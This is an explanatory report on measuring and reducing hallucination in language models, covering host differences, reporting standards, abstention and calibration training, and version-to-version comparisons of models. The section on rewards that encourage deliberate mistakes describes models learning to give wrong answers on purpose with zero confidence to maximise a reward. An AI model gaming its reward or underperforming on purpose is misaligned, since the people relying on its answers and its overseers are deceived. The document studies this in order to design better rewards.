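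A bug in Claude Code that cleared earlier reasoning caused context forgetting without any change to the model. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the session history so that the model can later refer to its reasons for earlier edits. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper and faster. Instead, the software kept deleting all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. Claude then repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

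The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Few of those checks would have involved a session that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault, one of them by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When the company later had its own models review the faulty code, with the surrounding code for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

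The length limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

None of the three problems affected the API. Someone who tested Opus 4.6 through the API in February and again in early April should have found no difference, while the same model in Claude Code was reasoning less and, in some sessions, forgetting its own plans. This is a strong reason to test the finished product as well as the model.

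Users can sometimes find such changes in their own records. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, and the mix of tasks may have changed over time. But counts of logged actions are more useful to an investigator than an impression that a model has become worse.

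### The same weights on different hosts

When a company releases a model's weights, other companies can run the model and sell access to it. They may change it to save money, for example by quantization, which stores the weights with less precision. They also set limits on input and output, and they sometimes make mistakes. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 endpoints for four Llama models gave detectably different output from the weights Meta released.

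Artificial Analysis (2026) now measures how much accuracy each host preserves. It runs the official weights on its own servers as a reference, then gives the same tests to each host. The tests cover tool use, scientific questions and long-context recall, each worth a third of the score. A score of 100% means that the host matches the reference. The launch version tested long-context recall with 25 questions from AA-LCR, each asked ten times.

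In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts of OpenAI's open model, with scores from 78% on Google Vertex to 104% on Amazon Bedrock. A score slightly above 100% can be due to chance. Eight of the hosts scored between 97% and 100%, so most hosts lose little, but large losses are common enough to check for. In August, Artificial Analysis found that most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

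A host's overall score can hide a loss in the ability a customer needs. If a host matched the reference on two of the tests but had only half its long-context recall, it would still score 83% overall. Someone choosing a host for long documents should check the recall result separately.

The causes were often ordinary. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b cut the context window, so the model did not receive the full text of long documents. On other hosts, it produced much less reasoning at the same requested effort. Some hosts of another model, GLM-5.2, set output limits so low that the model reached them before it finished reasoning, and the worst of these hosts got half the reference score or less on the scientific questions.

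Hosts can offer different context windows for the same model, even when they disclose the limits. Meta designed Llama 4 Scout for 10 million tokens, but *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that Cloudflare offered 131,000 at launch and Amazon Bedrock 3.5 million. Long windows are expensive to provide because the memory needed for earlier text grows with its length. A recall score measured at a million tokens would not have applied to Cloudflare's service at launch.

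Epoch AI says the choice of host causes the most variation in its test results for open models. Some hosts returned empty or shortened replies, and others refused requests when they received too many. In one case, the effort setting did not reach Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter, so gpt-oss scored the same at low, medium and high effort. Hosts also did noticeably worse with the new GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, which fits a wider pattern of new models having bugs that companies later fix. An early test can therefore make a model look worse than it will be in production a few months later.

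Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces six checks that customers and hosts can use. The first confirms that a host applies the required sampling settings, since wrong settings had caused many of the strange scores users reported. Another has the model solve competition mathematics problems with up to 98,000 tokens of output, because quantization and errors in stored context may not visibly harm a short answer.

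### What a report needs to state

Li and colleagues argue that the thing to measure is a service, not a model. They define a service by the model version, the host, the way programs connect to it, its context limit, price, speed and reliability, and the date. For hallucination and context forgetting, price matters little, but a report also has to describe the questions and the scoring. It should state:

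- the full name of the checkpoint, including any date, and when the test took place
- whether the model ran in an app, through its maker's API or on another host, and with what context and output limits
- the reasoning effort, the harness and its version, the tools and any instructions
- whether the score comes from one run, an average of several or the best of several
- the number of questions, where they came from and why the testers chose them
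- the numbers of correct, partly correct, wrong and declined answers, and who or what graded them
- how many requests failed for technical reasons, and how they affected the score

When Epoch AI compared hosts, it counted failed requests as wrong answers because it wanted the comparison to include reliability. In a hallucination test, the same choice would make a model on an overloaded server appear to invent facts. Counting the failures as declined answers would instead make the model look cautious.

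Readers can use these details to judge whether a result is likely to apply elsewhere. A test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 through DeepSeek's API, at default effort and without tools, is good evidence about an application that uses the same service and settings for similar questions. It is weaker evidence about a search agent built on the same model, and weaker still about the April preview.

Anthropic's products changed several times within weeks, so even a complete report can go out of date. A team that depends on a low error rate can save a set of its own questions and rerun it in the finished product after every known update and at regular intervals between updates. The team needs about 430 questions in each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong answers from 5% to 10%, and about 1,900 for a rise from 4% to 6%. These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and separate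 samples.

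## Training models to answer only when they know

A model's hallucination rate can fall after further training because it declines more questions of every kind, because it declines mainly the ones it would have got wrong, or because it knows or recalls more. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions, 400 correctly and 600 wrongly. The table shows how each change could affect its scores, using the AA-Omniscience formula for the hallucination rate.

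| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of attempts | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 600 | 0 | 100% | 60% | −20 |
| Declines half the questions at random | 200 | 300 | 500 | 37.5% | 60% | −10 |
| Declines 480 it would get wrong and 20 it would get right | 380 | 120 | 500 | 19% | 24% | +26 |
| Knows or recalls more | 700 | 300 | 0 | 100% | 30% | +40 |

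Declining at random cuts the hallucination rate by more than half, but the answers the model still gives are no more reliable. Random declining also raises the net score of any model that starts with more wrong answers than right ones, including this one. The model that learned more has the best net score, but its hallucination rate is still 100% because it never declines. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know how many right answers the model kept and what share of its attempts were wrong.

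### What a prompt can do without training

Retraining is worthwhile only if it works better than improving the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks a model for its confidence and states a payoff of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers asked for its best guess to see whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The table gives results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

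| | Answered, plain prompt | Wrong among answers | Answered, I-CALM | Wrong among answers | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53.3% | 56% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44.4% | 71% | 32.2% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68.3% | 45% | 51.5% | 80.5% |

GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and only 19% of its right ones, so it was declining selectively. When the researchers also counted the best guesses, the overall share of wrong answers changed little, because the prompt had improved the models' choice of when to answer without improving their knowledge. A simpler instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain worked less predictably, and Llama declined 99.8% of the questions under it.

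The models did not follow the payoffs exactly. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 70%, but 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. In a variant of the prompt, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from one point to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer earned only one, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of its right answers.

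### Rewarding a model for declining

Training can use the payoffs directly as rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This reward is the net score for a single question.

The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the replies that scored above the group's average more likely. A right answer gets +1, a wrong one −1, and declining 0. Suppose the model gives two right answers and five wrong ones, and declines once. The average reward is −3/8, so declining scores above average and becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +3/8, so declining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong. For comparison, the team also used a right-or-wrong reward, which gives −1 for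 declining as well as for a wrong answer.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the percentages of questions that Llama answered correctly and incorrectly from memory; it declined to answer the rest.

| | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 40.1 right, 44.5 wrong | 42.8 right, 57.2 wrong | 38.7 right, 16.3 wrong |
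| NaturalQuestions | 43.9 right, 49.2 wrong | 47.4 right, 52.6 wrong | 43.8 right, 30.9 wrong |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 right, 53.9 wrong | 40.2 right, 59.8 wrong | 33.2 right, 18.9 wrong |
| MuSiQue | 10.5 right, 64.7 wrong | 16.4 right, 83.6 wrong | 8.2 right, 16.0 wrong |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the model gave a few more right answers but never declined a question. The three-way reward lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 points and greatly reduced wrong answers, including on the three datasets not used in training. On CRAG, the share of attempts that were wrong fell from 53% to 30%. Most of this improvement came from declining questions the model would have answered wrongly. The model also became better at answering from documents: when it could read search results, its accuracy on CRAG rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

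The results on MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, show a limit of the method. Even after training, both models scored slightly below zero with or without search results, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

The experiment also included R-Tuning, an older method that uses supervised fine-tuning. The team sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target answer to "I don't know" if none was right. On CRAG without search results, this reduced Qwen's wrong answers from 48.1% to 21.9% of questions, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 14.5%. The share of its attempts that were wrong stayed at about 60%, much as if it had declined questions at random. With the three-way reward, Qwen answered 24.9% of questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly.

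R-Tuning also generalized poorly to school mathematics. The R-Tuned model declined to answer 91% of the problems in GSM8K, although the original model had scored 83% on the same set. The model trained with the three-way reward scored 84.6%.

The grader used during training matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded TruthRL's answers with a simple rule, the trained model gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of the CRAG questions. But its net score was −3.6, which means it gave almost no right answers either, because it had learned to decline nearly every question.

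Stronger models gained less from the three-way reward. When the models had search results, it raised the net score on CRAG from 2 to 27 for Llama 3.2 3B, from 29 to 40 for Qwen2.5 32B and from 32 to 41 for Llama 3.3 70B. The gains might be even smaller for the best models of late 2026, whose developers may already use similar rewards.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of teaching a model to decline, developers can teach it to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and its reward is

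reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81.

If the model's true chance of being right is p and it states a chance of q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, the reward is highest when the model states its true chance. The reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

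The team trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting passages. They removed some of the passages needed to answer so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The table compares RLCR with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The other questions in the table come from six datasets, including SimpleQA and school mathematics.

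| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other questions it halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. On SimpleQA the error was 0.34, and the model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

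On CommonsenseQA, an easy set, the model trained with RLCR had a larger calibration error (0.30) than the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward (0.09). The second model's error was low because it gave 85 to 100% confidence on everything and happened to get 91% of these questions right. A calibration result from a single set of questions can therefore be misleading.

Asking a model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less than changing the reward. When prompted to do this, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward had a calibration error of 0.39 on the other questions, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.26 even without reasoning about its uncertainty.

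RLCR alone does not reduce the number of wrong answers, because the model still answers every question. The user or the surrounding software has to decide how much confidence is enough to accept an answer. That cutoff is useful only to the extent that the model's confidence is accurate on the questions people ask.

### Rewards that encourage deliberate mistakes

Small changes to a confidence reward can teach a model to stop trying to answer correctly. Tan, Lin and colleagues compared such rewards on three small models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model can earn the maximum by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

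Adding a point for a right answer, as RLCR does, removes this incentive, but doubling the Brier term brings part of it back. An honest model's average reward is then 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberate mistake with 0% confidence earns zero, so it scores higher on hard questions. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
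|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR's reward | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier term doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier term only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which is an honest way to decline, so not all of the lost accuracy is harmful. But on DeepMath, a set of harder mathematics problems, doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy to almost zero, although the same model could get 39 to 53% right with the right-or-wrong reward. The doubled term did almost no damage on BigMath, another mathematics set, so a developer who tested only on BigMath would have missed the problem.

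The comparison supports RLCR's design, because models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with the right-or-wrong reward, which were the most overconfident. However, the main tests used the same kinds of questions as training, so they do not show whether calibration carries over to other subjects.

### Checking answers with a separate selector

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate system to decide which answers to show. In October 2026, Terven and colleagues compared this approach to reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B. They used the confidence-threshold scoring described earlier, scaled so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong answer loses t and declining to answer earns zero.

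They tested two ways of checking the original model's answers. The simple filter asks the model whether its answer is true, converts the response into a probability using 500 sample questions, and shows the answer only if that probability is above a threshold. The learned selector works the same way but uses a small add-on to the model, which was trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong. The table averages results over thresholds of 65% and 85%, and the best reinforcement-learning variant is the one with the highest average score. The training questions came from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open was new to every method.

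| | TriviaQA questions answered | Wrong among answers | Average score, TriviaQA | Average score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Simple filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Declining everything | 0% | none | 0 | 0 |

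The selector answered more TriviaQA questions than the simple filter, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. It was again the best of these methods on NQ-Open, but it scored lower than it would have by declining every question. As with TruthRL on MuSiQue, a model can improve a lot on unfamiliar questions and still be wrong so often that, under the chosen penalty, it would score higher by not answering them.

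The reinforcement-learning results are less clear. The team ran four variants three times each, and which variants did better changed from run to run. But in earlier experiments with three models, a reward that penalized wrong answers did better than a right-or-wrong reward on both question sets, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Penalizing wrong answers therefore seems to help, but the best way to do it is unsettled.

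A model has to decline some questions before reinforcement learning can teach it when to decline. If all eight sampled replies to a question are answers, the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, and comparing each reward with the group's average cancels out the reduction. Llama already declined about 15% of CRAG questions before its TruthRL training, which may have helped. TruthRL also used a language model as its grader, whereas Terven and colleagues trained on only 504 questions and required an exact match with a list of accepted answers.

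Exact matching probably makes the error rates in the table too high. The team reviewed 62 replies that it had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. The sample was not random, so this does not give an overall error rate for the grading. Correcting the grades of the reviewed replies barely changed the selector's lead over the simple filter on TriviaQA.

### How post-training can make guessing worse

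Teaching a model new facts can encourage hallucination. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning examples containing facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than ones that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned the new facts, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

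Later work supports this finding and offers possible explanations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites one study that found a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way its training examples responded to unfamiliar facts. If those examples always give a confident answer, the model learns to do the same. Another study it cites found that newly learned names become more likely to appear in unrelated contexts.

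The TruthRL experiments support the same conclusion. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on CRAG's answers, Llama answered 71.1% of questions incorrectly, up from 44.5%, and 28.9% correctly, down from 40.1%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of new facts, because the examples also taught the model never to decline to answer.

The evidence on calibration is more mixed. GPT-4 lost calibration during post-training, which included learning from human preferences. Newer experiments mostly test rewards for correct answers, not preference training. Damani and colleagues found that a right-or-wrong reward increased calibration error on unfamiliar questions from 0.40 to 0.46 for the Qwen2.5 base model. But the error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo 2, which had already had post-training, and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Both of these models were overconfident before this training,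 and the reward did not correct it.

Reinforcement learning can also make models answer questions that have no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On one set of unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% before this training and 8% after.

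One problem described a list of consecutive numbers with one number erased, gave the average of the rest and asked which number was erased. The researchers had deleted the detail that the list started at 1, so many answers were possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for declining them. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 85% of the unanswerable mathematics problems, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 90% to 85%. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training problems.

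The training seemed to carry over to general knowledge. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. But a model that declined every factual question would also score well on this test. The researchers did not check whether their models still answered factual questions that have answers, so the result does not show that the models could distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

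*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar loss with a wider range of questions. The test has more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its medicine dose. A language model judges whether each reply declines to answer or expresses enough doubt, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

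The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models were 24% less likely to decline to answer when they should, even in mathematics and science. Letting one of them reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not make it better at declining, and made it worse on one set of problems.

The team also tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly made the models better at declining, but made them worse at it on questions with missing details, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, made the models decline less often. This fits the results of Shi and colleagues and the loss of abstention under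 TruthRL's right-or-wrong reward.

In AbstentionBench, reasoning models often produced signs of doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models can detect internally that a problem has no solution, yet their answers do not indicate this. Training models to reflect these signs of uncertainty in their answers may therefore be part of the remedy. AbstentionBench covers only models from 2024 and early 2025, and not all reasoning models answer this way, since the later gpt-5-thinking-mini was cautious on SimpleQA.

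## Hallucination before and after a model is retrained

The controlled experiments on training used fairly small models and known rewards. Outsiders studying the much larger models that companies sell have to compare the same product before and after an update. DeepSeek's V4-Flash allows an unusually clean comparison because its size and architecture stayed the same between the April 2026 preview and the July release. The retrained model was much better at agent work, but it still answered more than half of the AA-Omniscience questions incorrectly.

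### DeepSeek V4-Flash in April and July

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both versions. Each has 284 billion weights, with 13 billion active at a time. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the July version as a fine-tune. The April hallucination rate in the table comes from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026).

| | April preview | July release |
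|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests | 40 | 50 |
| GDPval-AA, a test of office work (Elo rating) | 1189 | 1559 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 37% | 37% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 96% | 84% |
| AA-Omniscience net score | −23 | −16 |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions (derived) | 60% | 53% |
| Partly correct or declined (derived) | 3% | 10% |

In GDPval-AA, a judge compares two models' work on the same task, and the wins and losses determine chess-style ratings. With a gap of 370 points, the judge should prefer the July version's work about 89% of the time. The index figures are also comparable. The preview scored 47 at launch, but Artificial Analysis later revised the index, and the preview scores 40 on the revised version.

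The hallucination rate improved much less. The July version gave about seven fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, a reduction of 12%. With 6,000 questions, the standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But the July version's hallucination rate is still high, at 84%. Artificial Analysis compares it to those of GPT-5.6 Terra (85%) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (82%).

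Controlled training has produced larger reductions. TruthRL's three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers on CRAG by nearly two thirds while lowering accuracy by 1.4 points. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it suggests that DeepSeek could have made V4-Flash more cautious. The retraining may have been aimed mainly at agent work, where the gains were largest.

### Did V4-Flash decline the right questions?

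The July version declined more questions, or answered more of them partly correctly, without getting fewer right. Declining at random would probably have lowered the number it got right. The preview attempted about 97% of the questions and got 38% of those right, so cutting its attempts to 90% at random would have lowered its overall accuracy from 37% to about 34%. Rounding could hide a drop of up to one point, but not a drop of three.

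So the model probably declined mostly questions that it would have got wrong. It may instead have declined some questions that the preview got right and made up the loss by recalling other facts, perhaps because it reasoned better. Some wrong answers may also have become partly correct, which would lower the hallucination rate without more abstentions. The overall scores cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing the two versions' answers to each question would.

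The answers that the July version of V4-Flash still gave were only slightly more reliable than before. Assuming the model declined every question in the table's last row, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 62% to 59%.

V4-Flash's accuracy did not rise, which suggests that DeepSeek did not train it on the test's published questions. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the 6,000 questions, and learning the answers to all 600 would have raised accuracy by about six points. It is harder to rule out that the model only became better at following the test's instruction to admit ignorance, an instruction few users give.

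### The missing figure for V4-Pro

The preview of the larger V4-Pro had a hallucination rate of 94% and a net score of −10, which together imply that it got about 43% of the questions right and 53% wrong. The retrained V4-Flash gave about the same share of wrong answers, but it declined more questions and got fewer right. It had overtaken the V4-Pro preview on the Intelligence Index, by 50 to 44, but its net score on AA-Omniscience was still six points lower.

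The official V4-Pro followed in August. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek launches V4 Pro at prices up to 14 times higher* reports that it scored 53 on the index, up nine points from the preview, but gives no hallucination rate. The article compares the 53 with a score of 40 for V4-Flash, which was the April preview's score. V4-Pro led the July release of V4-Flash by only three points.

V4-Flash's hallucination rate fell as its overall score rose, but the rise in V4-Pro's overall score in August doesn't reliably show whether its hallucination rate fell too. In DeepSeek's previous upgrade, the V4-Pro preview scored 10 points higher on the index than its predecessor, V3.2, and 11 points higher on AA-Omniscience, yet Artificial Analysis found that its hallucination rate had gone up. The preview answered more questions correctly than V3.2, but on the questions it didn't answer correctly, it more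 often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

### OpenAI's August update to ChatGPT

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's models on 6 August 2026 and tested them on prompts closer to what people ask. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) covers new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to use the July versions of both models. For a time, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to different models in different products, so the August results do not apply to the version then used in Codex.

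OpenAI used three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

As with GPT-5.2, a language model with web access checked the replies, and OpenAI measured errors per claim and per response. Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. Luna's were more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

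The flagged conversations could favour a new model even if it were no more reliable. Suppose two models each make an error in 100 of 1,000 conversations, but both fail in only 50 of the same ones. If a tester collects the 100 in which the first model failed and runs both models on them, the second will appear to make half as many errors. OpenAI's flagged conversations came from several earlier models, which weakens this effect but may not remove it. But Sol's improvement was about as large on the first set, which OpenAI did not choose from users' complaints, so this selection effect cannot explain the whole result.

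Shorter replies could also explain part of the 60% drop in errors, but probably not all of it. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations reported in the same document, Sol's replies averaged 1,514 characters, about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. A similar difference on the hallucination prompts would mean roughly a fifth fewer claims. On a harder version of HealthBench for clinicians, Sol's replies were slightly longer.

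The main weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.5 Instant is a different model, so the 60% reduction combines everything that changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, including any change in pretraining or size. Comparing the July and August versions of Sol would come much closer to isolating the effect of the update. The reasoning setting also matters, but OpenAI does not specify which one it used for the hallucination tests. It ran its safety tests at the lowest setting that ChatGPT uses and its capability tests at the highest.

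OpenAI also warns that the results do not measure how common errors are in ordinary use, because it chose prompts on which models are likely to hallucinate. The reduction across all ChatGPT conversations could be larger or smaller than the 60% found on these prompts.

### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Much larger falls appear between generations of Google's Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview took first place on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, mainly because of its higher accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its accuracy was 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader on accuracy. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview's hallucination rate as 88%, but wrongly describes this as a share of all answers.

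Google's next model guessed much less often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell to 50% in February 2026, while accuracy stayed about the same. The table also includes Gemini 4 Carbon, which was scored on the newer version of the test.

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test version | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
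| Accuracy | 54% | 53% | about 59% (derived) |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 50% | 11% |
| Net score | 13 | about 30 (derived) | 54 |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions (derived) | about 41% | about 24% | under 5% |
| Partly correct or declined (derived) | about 5% | about 24% | about 37% |

The change from Gemini 3 to 3.1 is stronger evidence of selective abstention than the V4-Flash update. Gemini 3.1 attempted about 76% of the questions, compared with 95% for Gemini 3. If it had skipped the additional questions at random, its accuracy across all questions would have fallen to about 43%, but it stayed at 53%. The share of attempts that were wrong fell from 43% to 31%.

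Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if Google had kept the pretrained model and changed only the post-training. Gemini 3.1 also has the same price and context window as its predecessor. However, these similarities do not prove that the two models share their pretraining, because a new base model with similar knowledge would also give similar accuracy.

Scores for an unchanged model can also shift slightly. A later Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 56% accuracy and a net score of 16, up from 54% and 13. Gemini 3.1's net score also rose, to 33, so the gap between the two models was still 17 points. Comparing two models on the same edition of a leaderboard is therefore safer than comparing the scores each had at launch.

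Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the series, at 4%. It made fewer errors than Carbon but also gave fewer correct answers. Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores on the November leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, where third place was 46, so its net score was no higher than that. With a 4% hallucination rate, it can have answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, compared with about 59% for Carbon.

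The change from version 1 to version 1.1 of the test probably explains little of the fall in Gemini's rate from 50% to 4%. Removing easy questions has little effect on the rate, as explained earlier, though the new and corrected questions could have changed it. Claude Fable 5.1's published scores imply rates of about 73% on the old version and 69% on the new one, and a similar shift would explain only a small part of Gemini's improvement. But Gemini 4 is a new generation, so its results cannot show how much of the improvement came from post-training.

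### GLM-5 and the cost of caution

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) reports an even larger fall in one step, between two models from the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM-5's hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's because GLM-5 more often declined to answer. The net score rose from −36 for GLM-4.7 to −1 for GLM-5.

These figures imply that GLM-5 also answered fewer questions correctly. GLM-4.7's hallucination rate was at most 100%, so GLM-5's was at most 44%. At those rates, the net scores correspond to an accuracy of about 32% for GLM-4.7 and 30% for GLM-5. The gap is wider if GLM-4.7's rate was lower. At a hallucination rate of 90% for GLM-4.7, for example, the accuracies would be about 28% and 25%.

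Accuracy fell only from 32% to 30%, although GLM-5 declined far more questions than GLM-4.7. In the extreme case, GLM-4.7 attempted every question and GLM-5 attempted about 61% of them. Declining that many at random would have cut accuracy to about 19%, so GLM-5 evidently declined much more often on questions it was likely to get wrong.

Z.AI changed much more than the post-training between GLM-4.7 and GLM-5. It increased the number of weights from 355 billion to 744 billion and the pretraining data from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens, and it changed the design for handling long texts. More weights and data would normally make a model more accurate, so the added caution probably caused the lower accuracy. But the comparison cannot show how much the same post-training would have achieved on GLM-4.7.

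Model size alone does not explain these differences in hallucination rate. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026) argued that very large models had failed to learn to say "I don't know", contrasting V4-Pro's 94% hallucination rate with the 28% of GLM-5.2, a later and smaller model. But GLM-5 was twice the size of GLM-4.7 and hallucinated much less. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2* pointed out that the V4-Flash preview had the highest hallucination rate of all, though it was less than half the size of GLM-5.2. V4-Flash's rate then fell by 12 points with no change in size.

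### Updates that raised the rate

Small updates can lower the hallucination rate too. On a leaderboard from spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 0309 at 22% and a second version of the same model at 17%. But updates sometimes raise the rate, as with DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4.

Claude Opus 5, mentioned earlier, had both a higher net score and a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The Hacker News commenter gives Opus 4.8's accuracy as 47%. With a hallucination rate of 36%, it therefore answered about 19% of all questions wrongly, for a net score of 28. Opus 5's net score was seven points higher, at about 35, and its hallucination rate was 50%, so it answered about 57% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly.

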